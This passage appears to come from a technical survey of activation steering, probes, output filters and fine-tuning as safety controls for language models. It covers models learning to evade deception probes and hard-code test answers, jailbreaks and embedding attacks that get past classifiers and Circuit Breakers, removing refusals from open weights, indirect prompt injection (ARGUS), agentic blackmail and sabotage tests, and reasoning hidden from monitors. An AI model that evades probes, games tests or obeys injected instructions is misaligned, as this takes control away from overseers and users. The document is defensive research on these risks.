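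Following a probe's gradient or training against a reward does not reliably steer a model better than a random direction does. In Poupart and colleagues' grid with two routes, K-Steer, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, raised the use of the preferred route from 43 to 45 per cent, but so did a random direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of steering towards correct answers, including a probe's gradient and an adapter trained by reinforcement learning. The adapter raised its reward during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. Probe directions can work, however. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), moving along a learned correctness direction from its most negative to its most positive setting changed Qwen2-7B's results by 9.1 percentage points on 617 held-out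 questions, while random directions had no significant effect. Without such a comparison with random directions, a better score is weak evidence that a probe direction works.

Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to changes along only about 25 to 50 directions, roughly 1 per cent of the activation's dimensions. A probe can also read information from the other directions, but changing the activation along them has almost no effect on the output. This could explain why a probe that classifies well may steer poorly. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions partly helped. Steering scores improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The restricted probes often steered about as well as a plain difference of means, which is much easier to compute.

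A model trained against a probe can also learn to score well by evading it. *The Obfuscation Atlas* studies this in a coding environment where models naturally learn to cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. Some models trained against a deception detector stayed honest, while others became deceptive in ways that evaded it. How the score is used in training seems to matter. *Honesty Is a Race* (Fel et al., 2026) found that a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score was part of training, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. With such a gradient, the optimiser can compute exactly which activations to change, which it can't do from a score that is only added to the reward.

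The strongest check is a second monitor that the controller never optimises. It should use different layers and training examples, since a copy trained on the same data would probably give the same weight to polite wording. If the score the controller optimises improves and the second monitor's does not, the controller has probably found a shortcut. The check weakens when a developer uses the second monitor to choose between controllers. If each bad controller has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, a developer who tries 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes.

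### States the controller never saw in training

A running controller has to score states that its own corrections have altered, as does the robot arm planner of Ravula and Ramesh. If the controller's training data came from the unsteered model, it has to extrapolate to score these states.

Probe directions make the problem worse because the factor $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which ordinary activations vary little. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.5 along another. A push of length 5 is half a standard deviation along the first axis but ten standard deviations along the second. A probe with a small $\lambda$ gives more weight to the second axis, so pushing along the probe direction quickly leads to activations that the unsteered model almost never produces.

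Some of the pushes that Gao and colleagues calculated were very long. When they steered the model away from hate speech, the median length was 4.7, but the longest push, at layer 26, had a length of 249. If an ordinary activation at that layer had a length of 100, adding a perpendicular push of 249 would produce a vector of length 268. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so later layers would receive the original content at about 37 per cent of its usual strength.

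Gentle steering is much less disruptive. Shafran and Geva found that while text remained reasonably fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. Other tokens gained a substantial share only when the push was strong enough to damage fluency. This is reassuring about side effects, but it limits what a controller can do late in a reply. If $q$ is the total probability of the tokens that express a concept, the first-order effect of a push is proportional to

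$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

At the start of a reply, refusal words might have a probability of 0.3, and this factor is 0.46. Halfway through a compliant answer, the probability might be 0.001, which reduces the factor to 0.03. The same push is then less than a tenth as effective. A controller can compensate by pushing harder, but this moves it further from its training data, and intervening early avoids the need to do so.

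Successful steering does not show that the model is in a normal state, because a steering vector may work through a shortcut instead of the model's natural computation (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). The main remedy is to collect new data with the controller switched on, label the resulting text, retrain the controller and repeat. Each round changes the controller and therefore the states the model enters, so a developer should continue until the scores on fresh steered text stop getting worse.

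Limiting the size of interventions keeps the controller closer to the data it has. A limit on length alone has the weakness of treating all directions alike, which Poupart and colleagues avoid by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. In the grid, a requested divergence of 0.1 produced an average measured divergence of 0.097. For language models, the choice of test text matters. Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect on neutral sentences and warn that equal changes there do not necessarily mean equal disruption in a particular task. A limit for a coding assistant should therefore be measured on coding conversations.

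### Updates that change what a reading means

A probe trained on one set of weights can fail after the model is fine-tuned. Suppose a harmful feature lies along $(1,\, 0)$, the probe reads that direction, and the controller acts on readings above 1.5. Suppose fine-tuning then rotates the feature's direction by 60 degrees. A feature of strength 2 now gives a reading of 1, so the controller does nothing. Even if it did act, its push along the new direction would be only half as strong.

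Retraining the probe on the updated model would give excellent accuracy but would not show whether the original probe still works. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, Nabi found that after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a retrained probe was as accurate as before but its direction had rotated. A developer therefore has to test the probe that is actually in use. Some updates do less damage. *Honesty Is a Race* also describes work by Shi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning made a model worse at saying that it did not know an answer, but probes from the original model, applied unchanged, could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

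General-purpose sensors may be the most fragile. Taufeeque and colleagues could still train a probe to separate hacked code from honest code after reinforcement learning on code, but new probes for deception in general did much worse. A developer who relies on one deception probe for every kind of task should check it on each kind.

When a new model replaces the old one entirely, a controller's sensor (the probe) may transfer better than its actuator (the steering vector). Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of three models from different companies, using only neutral text. Probes transferred with these maps kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Difference-of-means vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect, and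 did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Even the probes' smaller loss can matter at the strict thresholds that a controller needs. For example, a probe that keeps 85 per cent of its lead over chance drops from an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.89. If the scores of both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, then at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless examples, the share of harmful examples it catches would fall from 56 to 28 per cent. A transferred probe is a useful starting point, but it needs fresh labels before deployment.

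A model fine-tuned with the controller switched on can also adapt to it. Suppose the controller subtracts 2 units along a direction at layer 20, which makes rewarded tasks harder to finish. Training may change layer 21 so that it adds the 2 units back. The reading at layer 20 would still look safe, but the subtraction would no longer affect the output. Tests after an update should therefore check the actuator as well as the sensor, by applying a known push and measuring whether the text changes as much as it did before. The test should also be repeated after changes to decoding settings, numerical precision or system prompts.

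### Refusals and hidden symptoms

A policy trained only to maximise a safety score can do so by refusing everything. Adding a reward for helpfulness prevents this, but the two rewards are hard to balance. Suppose a useful answer earns 1 point and a harmful one loses 100. The best policy then refuses every request whose estimated risk is above about 1 per cent. If a poor risk estimate assigns many harmless questions a risk of 2 per cent, the policy refuses all of them and still earns the highest reward available.

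A score can also improve because the visible errors disappear while the more serious ones remain. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They classed wrong answers as uncertain or confident by how often the model repeated them in five samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering turned 44 per cent of the uncertain errors into admissions of not knowing, but only 5 per cent of the confident ones. It also made the model abstain on 7 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly.

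Of 439 errors, 180 were uncertain and 259 were confident. Steering removed about 92 of the 439, which raised the share of confident errors from 59 per cent to about 71 per cent. Saying "I don't know" is better than guessing, but a developer who tracked only the number of wrong answers would miss that the remaining ones were harder to spot. Steering rarely produced a correct answer when the model was capable of giving one, and steering in random directions did so about as often.

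Developers should therefore count refusals, useful answers and harmful answers separately during training, and set a fixed limit on how often the policy refuses harmless requests. Pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, are especially informative because a policy that refuses both has learned to avoid the topic. To detect hidden symptoms, developers need to measure outcomes that the policy cannot improve by changing its wording, such as whether a program passes tests that the model has never seen.

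### Tampering and misconfiguration

A controller is a set of files containing directions, thresholds, layer numbers and perhaps a small network. Anyone who can edit these files can alter the model's behaviour without changing its weights, so a checksum of the weights would not reveal the edit. Reversing the sign of a refusal vector is enough to make the controller suppress refusals. Attackers have also defeated activation-level defences without access to such files, as the adaptive attack on BarrierSteer showed.

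Honest mistakes can have the same effect, because the numbers in a controller file mean little without the model they belong to. In the middle layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a push or threshold that suits one model would be far too small or far too large for the other. Within one model, a single setting can cause the failure, as BarrierSteer's $\alpha$ did when it made Qwen refuse harmless questions.

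A controller can also fail if its weights are learned on rescaled activations and not converted back before use. Gao and colleagues divide each activation entry by its standard deviation $s_j$ before training, so a weight $w_j$ corresponds to $w_j/s_j$ in the model's own coordinates. If the weights are $(1,\, 1)$ and the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, the correct direction is proportional to $(0.1,\, 10)$. Without the conversion, the controller would push along $(1,\, 1)$ without raising an error.

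Developers can protect a controller the way they protect other safety-critical software. They can sign its files together with the exact model version, restrict who may change them, and log every intervention. At startup, the system can run a few stored prompts and compare the controller's readings and interventions with recorded values. This check would immediately catch a reversed sign or a wrong layer, but the signature is still needed to catch edits that affect only rare inputs.

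### Verifying a neural barrier

Verification aims to prove a property for all activations in a region, not just the finite number that testing examines. Lutkus and colleagues list approaches including solvers that search for counterexamples, bounds propagated through the network, convex optimisation, statistical tests and Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the output can change with the input.

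Bound propagation is the easiest to follow by hand. Let

$$b(h) = 0.8 - \max(0,\, h_1 - h_2),$$

with $h_1$ between 0 and 0.4 and $h_2$ between $-0.2$ and 0.2. Then $h_1 - h_2$ lies between $-0.2$ and 0.6, the maximum lies between 0 and 0.6, and $b$ is at least 0.2. A few subtractions have proved the barrier positive at infinitely many points. The bounds become loose in deeper networks because the method forgets how quantities are related. If a network computes $\max(0, h_1)$ twice and subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always zero, but the bounds allow anything from $-0.4$ to 0.4.

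A Lipschitz constant limits how fast $b$ can change, so a grid of tested points can verify a whole region, but the grid becomes too large in high dimensions. If $b$ changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and is at least 0.2 at a tested point, it cannot be negative within a distance of 0.1. Even two grid points per dimension in a 4,096-dimensional space come to $2^{4096}$ points, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Lutkus and colleagues reduced their cart-and-pole system from four dimensions to two, where such methods are practical.

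For a language model, a safety proof would have to do more than show that $b$ is positive in some region. The barrier condition also concerns the next state, so the proof would have to bound the effects of attention, the remaining layers and every possible sampled token. It would also need a formal definition of harmful text, which nobody has. Verification can show that a controller's correction has the effect the formula specifies, but not that the learned score matches harm.

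Simpler barriers make even this limited proof easier, and linear ones also avoid errors from curved boundaries. When Tran and colleagues replaced the neural networks in their 14 combined barriers with linear probes, the rate of harmful replies rose from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent, still far below the rate without steering. A developer who needs a correction that can be checked exactly may well accept this increase.

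### When to stop steering

Limits on intervention size mean that some corrections will fall short, so the controller needs a rule for what happens next. To first order, a push of length at most $R$ can raise the barrier by no more than

$$R\,\lVert \nabla b \rVert.$$

With $R = 0.5$ and a gradient of length 2, the controller can raise the score by at most 1. If the score is $-1.4$, it can calculate before acting that no permitted push will be enough. It should then stop generation and return a fixed, prewritten refusal, because a refusal generated from the current state would depend on the same doubtful activations. The same fallback makes sense when an activation lies far outside the training data or when the two monitors give different results.

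Frequent fallbacks would make a chatbot useless, so their rate on ordinary conversations needs a separate limit. A sudden rise in that rate after an update is an early sign that readings have drifted. For an agent, a refusal may be the wrong response, as it was in ReGuard's driving task. Stopping halfway through a database migration can leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting, so the developer has to prepare a safe way to stop, such as restoring the last backup, and test it before the agent begins.

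## Comparison with fine-tuning and output filtering

Developers can already control a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it or filtering its output. In control theory terms, fine-tuning changes the system's dynamics, steering activations adds an input, and filtering blocks or replaces the output without changing the system. These differences determine what each approach can guarantee and whether it still works when an attacker finds a new kind of prompt or downloads the weights.

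### Dynamics, inputs and outputs

Let $x_k$ be the model's state at step $k$, $d_k$ what the user writes and $y_k$ the resulting text. Leaving out the randomness of sampling,

$$x_{k+1} = F_\theta(x_k, d_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k).$$

Fine-tuning replaces the weights $\theta$, while steering keeps them and adds a term $u_k$ to the first equation. A filter leaves both equations unchanged and releases the text only if its score $s(y_k)$ is acceptable.

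Suppose the state is a single number that grows by 20 per cent per step, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k$, and is unsafe above 1. Starting from 0.5, it passes 1 at the fourth step. Fine-tuning might change the factor to 0.8, so that the state shrinks. A controller that adds $u_k = -0.4\,x_k$ at each step has the same effect, but only if it can push that hard. If its push cannot exceed 0.1, the largest state it can keep from growing is 0.5, because $1.2 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.5$. From 0.6, the state keeps growing even at full push and passes 1 after nine steps. If the original system runs from 0.5 with only an output filter, the filter releases the first three outputs and blocks the fourth, without using the factor 1.2.

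Of the three methods, output filtering gives the strongest guarantee, but only relative to the filter's own score. If the filter checks the complete text before the user sees it, it blocks everything it scores as unsafe, whatever the prompt, weights or sampling settings. The score can still be wrong, and replies that are acceptable individually can be dangerous together. The filter also cannot turn a bad reply into a useful one, except by having the model generate another.

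A controller can adjust its intervention while the model is still writing the reply, but any guarantees proved for it depend on a model of how the internal states change and on interventions that are large enough. Fine-tuning offers no guarantee about any particular reply, because training lowers the average loss over examples, and a good test result bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. However, fine-tuning can change how the model responds at every layer and token at once, which a controller with a few steering directions cannot do.

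The approaches overlap. As an earlier section showed, a small edit to an MLP's output matrix can have exactly the same effect as a steering vector with a measured strength.

### How far fine-tuning reaches beyond its examples

Circuit Breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a form of fine-tuning with a target inside the model. Training adjusts the weights so that the new activation $h'$ on harmful text is perpendicular to the original activation $h$, while activations on harmless text stay close to where they were:

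$$\mathcal{L} = c_1 \max\left(0,\; \cos(h'_{\text{harm}},\, h_{\text{harm}})\right) + c_2\, \lVert h'_{\text{ok}} - h_{\text{ok}} \rVert.$$

If the original activation on a harmful passage is $(3, 4)$, a new activation of $(4, -3)$ adds nothing to the loss, because the cosine between the two is zero. Later layers then lack the information needed to continue the passage, and the reply usually breaks down into nonsense. The loss depends on the harmful content rather than the prompt that led to it, so the method also stopped many attacks that were not used in training. Later in 2024, however, Schwinn and Geisler broke the protected models in every test case by optimising the input embeddings directly instead of choosing words. This attack requires access to the weights, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download.

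Unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to delete dangerous knowledge, has a related weakness. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge through backdoor-like mechanisms instead of removing it. In control terms, the unsafe states still exist, and training has only blocked the usual routes to them.

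*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented recent case of alignment training. The test scenarios present an agent with an ethical dilemma in which it can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training replies also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the amount of such data brought it to about 1 per cent.

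A very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, did as well with 3 million tokens as those scenarios did with 85 million. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A model had checked each reply against Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and rewritten it. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent.

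The advice data also led to the best results on a broader automated audit. By contrast, training on close copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misalignment in held-out audits, so developers can no longer rely on the test to detect the misalignment that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

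Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In unfamiliar agentic settings, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about misbehaving AIs. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and later reinforcement learning did not undo such gains. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can also determine what a model learns afterwards. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different specifications of how to behave.

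Researchers at Anthropic still differ in emphasis on how well such training generalises. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts. These views are compatible, because the agents in the first study optimised against failures that public benchmarks already measure, whereas a model's character has to hold up in situations that no test covers.

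Steering and filtering also have this problem, because a probe or a text classifier learns from examples and can fail on inputs unlike them. Unlike with fine-tuning, however, a developer who finds such a failure can train a new probe or classifier without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest alternative to a steering vector is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compared these two methods, along with fine-tuning, on a large set of concepts using Google's Gemma-2 models. A judge gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The benchmark took the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scored zero on any of them scored zero overall, even if it expressed the concept well. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning,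 and most steering methods scored far lower.

Members of the same group later developed RePS, a method that trains steering vectors on preferences between replies. It narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. When the task was to suppress a concept, the vectors also kept working against jailbreak prompts that defeated an instruction in the prompt. The instruction and the attacker's text are both part of the model's input and compete with each other, whereas users of a hosted model cannot change the steering vector.

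AxBench's ranking conflicts with a count by Wehner and colleagues, who recorded which method won in each paper that compared steering with an alternative:

| Steering compared with | Controlled behaviour better / equally / worse | Preserved abilities better / equally / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Decoding-based methods | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

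Most of these comparisons come from papers that propose a steering method, as Wehner and colleagues warn, and researchers rarely publish a method that loses to a prompt. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each win, and some of the methods counted as steering train an intervention much as fine-tuning trains weights. AxBench, which ran many methods on one task, is better evidence about prompting, though its concepts mostly concern the content of a text rather than safety. The survey's most useful result for practice may be that steering beat fine-tuning in every comparison with fewer than 500 training samples.

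A fair comparison also has to hold the strength of the intervention constant, since a method can look better because it changed the model more. Poupart and colleagues did this in their two-route grid, with small policies rather than language models. They scaled each method to the same target for how far the action probabilities could move. Full fine-tuning then raised the use of the preferred route to 83 per cent, their steering vector to 80 per cent, and two compact forms of fine-tuning, ReFT and LoRA, to 77 and 75 per cent. The steering vector stored 32 numbers and full fine-tuning 484. In chess, each steering vector by itself improved predictions for its own tactic slightly more than fine-tuning did, with an average log-likelihood gain of 0.403 against 0.382. So at equal strength, a well-chosen steering vector can have nearly as much effect as changing all the weights, at least when the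 desired change is simple.

Prompting and steering can also handle different parts of a task. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) studied models that accept images, where a question such as "How can I make the item in the image?" may refer to a chair or a bomb. A safety prompt alone moved the model towards refusal in both cases. The two cases separated clearly only when the prompt also contained a short description of the image.

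Their method, MoRAS, uses this expanded prompt to estimate risk. It generates the first three tokens of a reply, measures how closely their probabilities resemble those of a typical refusal, and converts the similarity into a risk between 0 and 1. It then answers the original question while steering towards refusal in proportion to that risk. The safety prompt therefore never directly affects the reply to a harmless question. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and colleagues report that MoRAS reduced attack success by an average of 19.4 per cent compared with earlier runtime defences, with 1.6 times the throughput. Much of the speed gain is over methods that write a reply, check it and rewrite it.

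### Filters that read both text and activations

Tran and colleagues note that lists of forbidden words fail when an attacker paraphrases, and that using a language model to judge the text is more reliable but requires extra computation to run a second model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used the second approach, training classifiers for prompts and replies on synthetic examples derived from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

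The main threat was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that extracts answers to many dangerous questions. Testers attacked an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as the unprotected model's for most questions. A judge model graded each answer by counting how many topics from a rubric it covered, so an incomplete answer could still count as a success for the attacker. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

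The next generation of filters adds activation probes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks of prompt and reply with a classifier that reads the whole exchange, because a reply in code words can look harmless without the prompt that defines them. They then arranged the classifiers in a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive one. They also trained linear probes on the model's activations and combined them with the text classifiers. The system needs about one-fortieth of the compute of their baseline exchange classifier. It refuses 0.05 per cent of production traffic, or 50 exchanges in 100,000, compared with the 380 refusals that the older system added.

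A calculation with invented figures shows where such savings come from. Suppose a probe flags 99 per cent of harmful exchanges and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A large classifier checks only the flagged exchanges and, of those, confirms 97 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Together they block 96 per cent of all harmful exchanges and 0.05 per cent of all harmless ones. If the large classifier uses half as much compute as the model, running it on about 5 per cent of traffic adds 2.5 per cent to the compute required, compared with 50 per cent if it checked every exchange.

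The drawback is that exchanges the probe clears never reach the large classifier. If an attacker finds a writing style that cuts the probe's detection rate to 60 per cent, the cascade can block at most 60 per cent of those attacks, however good its second stage is. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, even though this produces many false alarms, and testers have to attack the probe specifically. Testers, including outsiders working through the security company HackerOne, spent over 1,700 hours attacking the newer system. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tried to break versions of it.

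### What developers deploy

Developers' documents describe deployed systems that read activations, but none that steer them for safety. *Constitutional Classifiers++* credits contributors for work on probe infrastructure and on monitoring classifiers on real traffic. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that their work on probes had informed safeguards against misuse in the public version of Gemini. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists automated offline monitoring and blocking classifiers among the safeguards for models used inside the company. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. This informs a decision about the model but does not intervene in any conversation.

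Companies do not disclose every safeguard, so some may use steering in their products without saying so. Steering at scale is possible. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude with one internal feature amplified so strongly that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. But this was a demonstration, and it showed how noticeable strong steering can be.

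Reading internal states is preferred to changing them because it carries less risk for users. When a probe in a cascade wrongly flags a harmless exchange, a second classifier usually corrects the mistake and the user notices nothing. When a controller is wrong, it alters the answer, and the user and developer may not notice that the answer has become worse. A developer can also run a new probe silently on real traffic for weeks before allowing it to block anything. A steering method cannot be tested this way, because its effect on the text appears only once it intervenes.

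Demand for reading activations is likely to grow. Lindsey argues that monitoring a model's written output is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A text filter is well suited to stopping weapon instructions, where the text itself is the danger, but less suited to catching an agent that conceals its reasons for acting.

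### Cost, updates and released weights

Fine-tuning adds no time per token once training is complete. Steering usually adds little, though activation-LQR in its published form slows generation noticeably. A text classifier can add far more computation than either unless a cascade limits how often it runs. It also delays the reply if it has to check the whole text first.

Filters are the easiest to update. A developer can replace one overnight without retesting the model's other abilities, and can keep the same text classifier when switching models. Removing a steering vector restores the original model exactly, but a new model needs new vectors and probes. A fine-tuned model can go back to its earlier weights only if the developer kept them, and doing so also discards anything else the training improved.

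Output filtering requires no access to the model's weights or activations. A company that uses a model through an API can apply its own filter to the output, but it usually cannot read or steer the activations, and it can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers this. Steering requires both the weights and control over the software that runs them, which in practice limits it to model providers and users of open models.

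This ranking reverses once the weights are public. Steering and filtering are software around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so downloaded copies keep it. It protects against casual misuse, but further training can undo it, and the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show how readily people remove refusals. Someone with time and the weights can also recover knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. For an open model, the only lasting protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start.

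### ARGUS: detect, steer, then filter

Wehner and colleagues found four papers that combine steering with prompting, fine-tuning or decoding methods, and all four report better control than either part gives alone. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) goes further by combining a detector, a controller and a filter in one system. It is designed to defend against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an image on a web page. These instructions are often harmless in themselves, for example to print an advertisement, so a refusal vector would not help. The controller's intervention must instead depend on whose instructions the model is following.

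Lu and colleagues took inputs that contained both a user's question and an injected instruction. They appended the correct response to either the question or the instruction, recorded the activation at the last token, and trained a logistic probe at each layer to tell the two cases apart. The probes were close to 100 per cent accurate at most layers. Shifting the models' activations along the probe's direction made them obey the attacker, and shifting them the opposite way made them obey the user.

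The push also damaged the answers somewhat, even when just strong enough to stop every attack. But more than one direction distinguishes the two behaviours. A second probe, forced to be perpendicular to the first, still exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. ARGUS therefore combines several such directions, with weights trained to maximise the likelihood of the correct answer to the user's question.

All three stages run within a single generation. During the first token, a probe in the early layers checks whether the input contains an injected instruction. If it does, ARGUS steers the middle layers at every token. It applies a fixed push at the first token. At each later token, it applies only the push needed to bring a probe's reading to a set level, as LiSeCo does. Here that level is a margin inside the range that indicates the model is following the user. At the last token, a probe in the late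 layers checks whether the model still followed the attacker. If so, ARGUS replaces the reply with a refusal.

The tests put ARGUS next to prompting, fine-tuning and a filter on the input. The table gives the results for images, with Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Defence | Injected instruction carried out | User's question answered correctly, with injection | User's question answered correctly, no injection | Added time per input |
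|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | 0 ms |
| Warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 ms |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 0 ms |
| Image editor that removes the instruction | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12,885 ms |
| ARGUS without the final filter | 4.3% | 46.4% | 49.6% | 3 ms |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

Steering without the final filter let through more image attacks than fine-tuning did, but fewer video and audio attacks. The advantage of ARGUS was that it did not lower the model's score on ordinary images, because its detector almost never raised a false alarm. Fine-tuning lowered that score by nine percentage points. The warning in the system prompt was unreliable. With audio, it raised the attacks' success rate from 12.6 to 27.9 per cent, perhaps because it drew the model's attention to the injected words. The editor worked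 perfectly on images but needed almost ten minutes per video.

The filter removed nearly all the remaining successes on images and reduced correct answers by only 0.1 percentage points. But it reads the last token, so the application has to hold back the whole reply until it is complete. An agent can easily wait before it executes a command, but a chatbot that displays text as it is generated cannot.

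These results are for an attacker who does not adapt. The test used one kind of trigger phrase and one instruction (to print some random strings), which appeared as black text on a white strip beside the picture. The phrase and the instruction both differed from the training examples, so the probes generalised to some extent. An attacker who tried many phrasings and kept the successful ones would be a much harder test.

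### When layers fail together

Two layers that each miss 5 per cent of attacks would together miss 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400, if their failures were independent. In general, if the layers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, the share that passes both is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 2.6 per cent, about ten times the simple product of their miss rates. If the second layer uses the same probe on the same activation with the same threshold, the correlation is 1 and the pair misses 5 per cent, the same as one layer alone.

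Separate probes can be correlated too, because some attacks are hard for any detector. Suppose 90 per cent of attacks are ordinary and each layer misses 1 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are unusual and each layer misses 60 per cent. Each layer then misses 6.9 per cent overall, and multiplying the two averages predicts a joint failure rate of about 0.5 per cent. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, the true rate is

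$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 \approx 3.6\%.$$

An attacker who learns which attacks are unusual will use only those, and 36 per cent of them will succeed.

ARGUS has both kinds of weakness. Its final filter uses the same probes that supplied the steering directions, but at later layers. This may catch cases where the effect of steering didn't last. But the probes at all layers were trained on the same examples, so an injection unlike any of them could make both the steering and the filter fail. Pushing an activation along a probe's direction can also improve that probe's later readings without changing the text, as the previous section explained.

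The detector creates a further dependence, because ARGUS skips both steering and filtering when it finds no injection. Let $m$ be the share of injections that the detector misses and $a$ the success rate without any defence. Let $s$ be the success rate after steering and $f$ the share of those successes that the filter lets through. If $m$ is unrelated to how well an attack works, the overall success rate is

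$$m\,a + (1-m)\,s f.$$

For images, $a$ is 25.1 per cent and $sf$ is 0.1 per cent. With a perfect detector, 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed. If a new disguise gets past the detector 20 per cent of the time, the rate rises to about 5.1 per cent, and no improvement to the steering or the filter can bring it below 5 per cent. Running the filter on every reply would remove this limit but would cause some additional refusals on clean inputs.

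A developer can pair an activation controller with a text filter trained on different data, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs. The filter does not take the altered activations as input, so it checks only whether the resulting reply is safe. The two may still make some of the same errors, for instance if the same judge model labelled both training sets. Fine-tuning the model first reduces the number of attacks that reach either layer, but the developer then has to recalibrate the controller's probes on the new weights.

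The developer can measure the dependence by testing the second layer on attacks that got past the first, but this takes many attempts. If the first layer stops 98 per cent, 1,000 attempts leave only 20, and even if the second layer stops all 20, its true miss rate on such attacks could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent requires about 300 attacks that get past the first layer, or 15,000 attempts. Switching off the first layer would add test cases, but they would mostly be the easy attacks that it normally stops.
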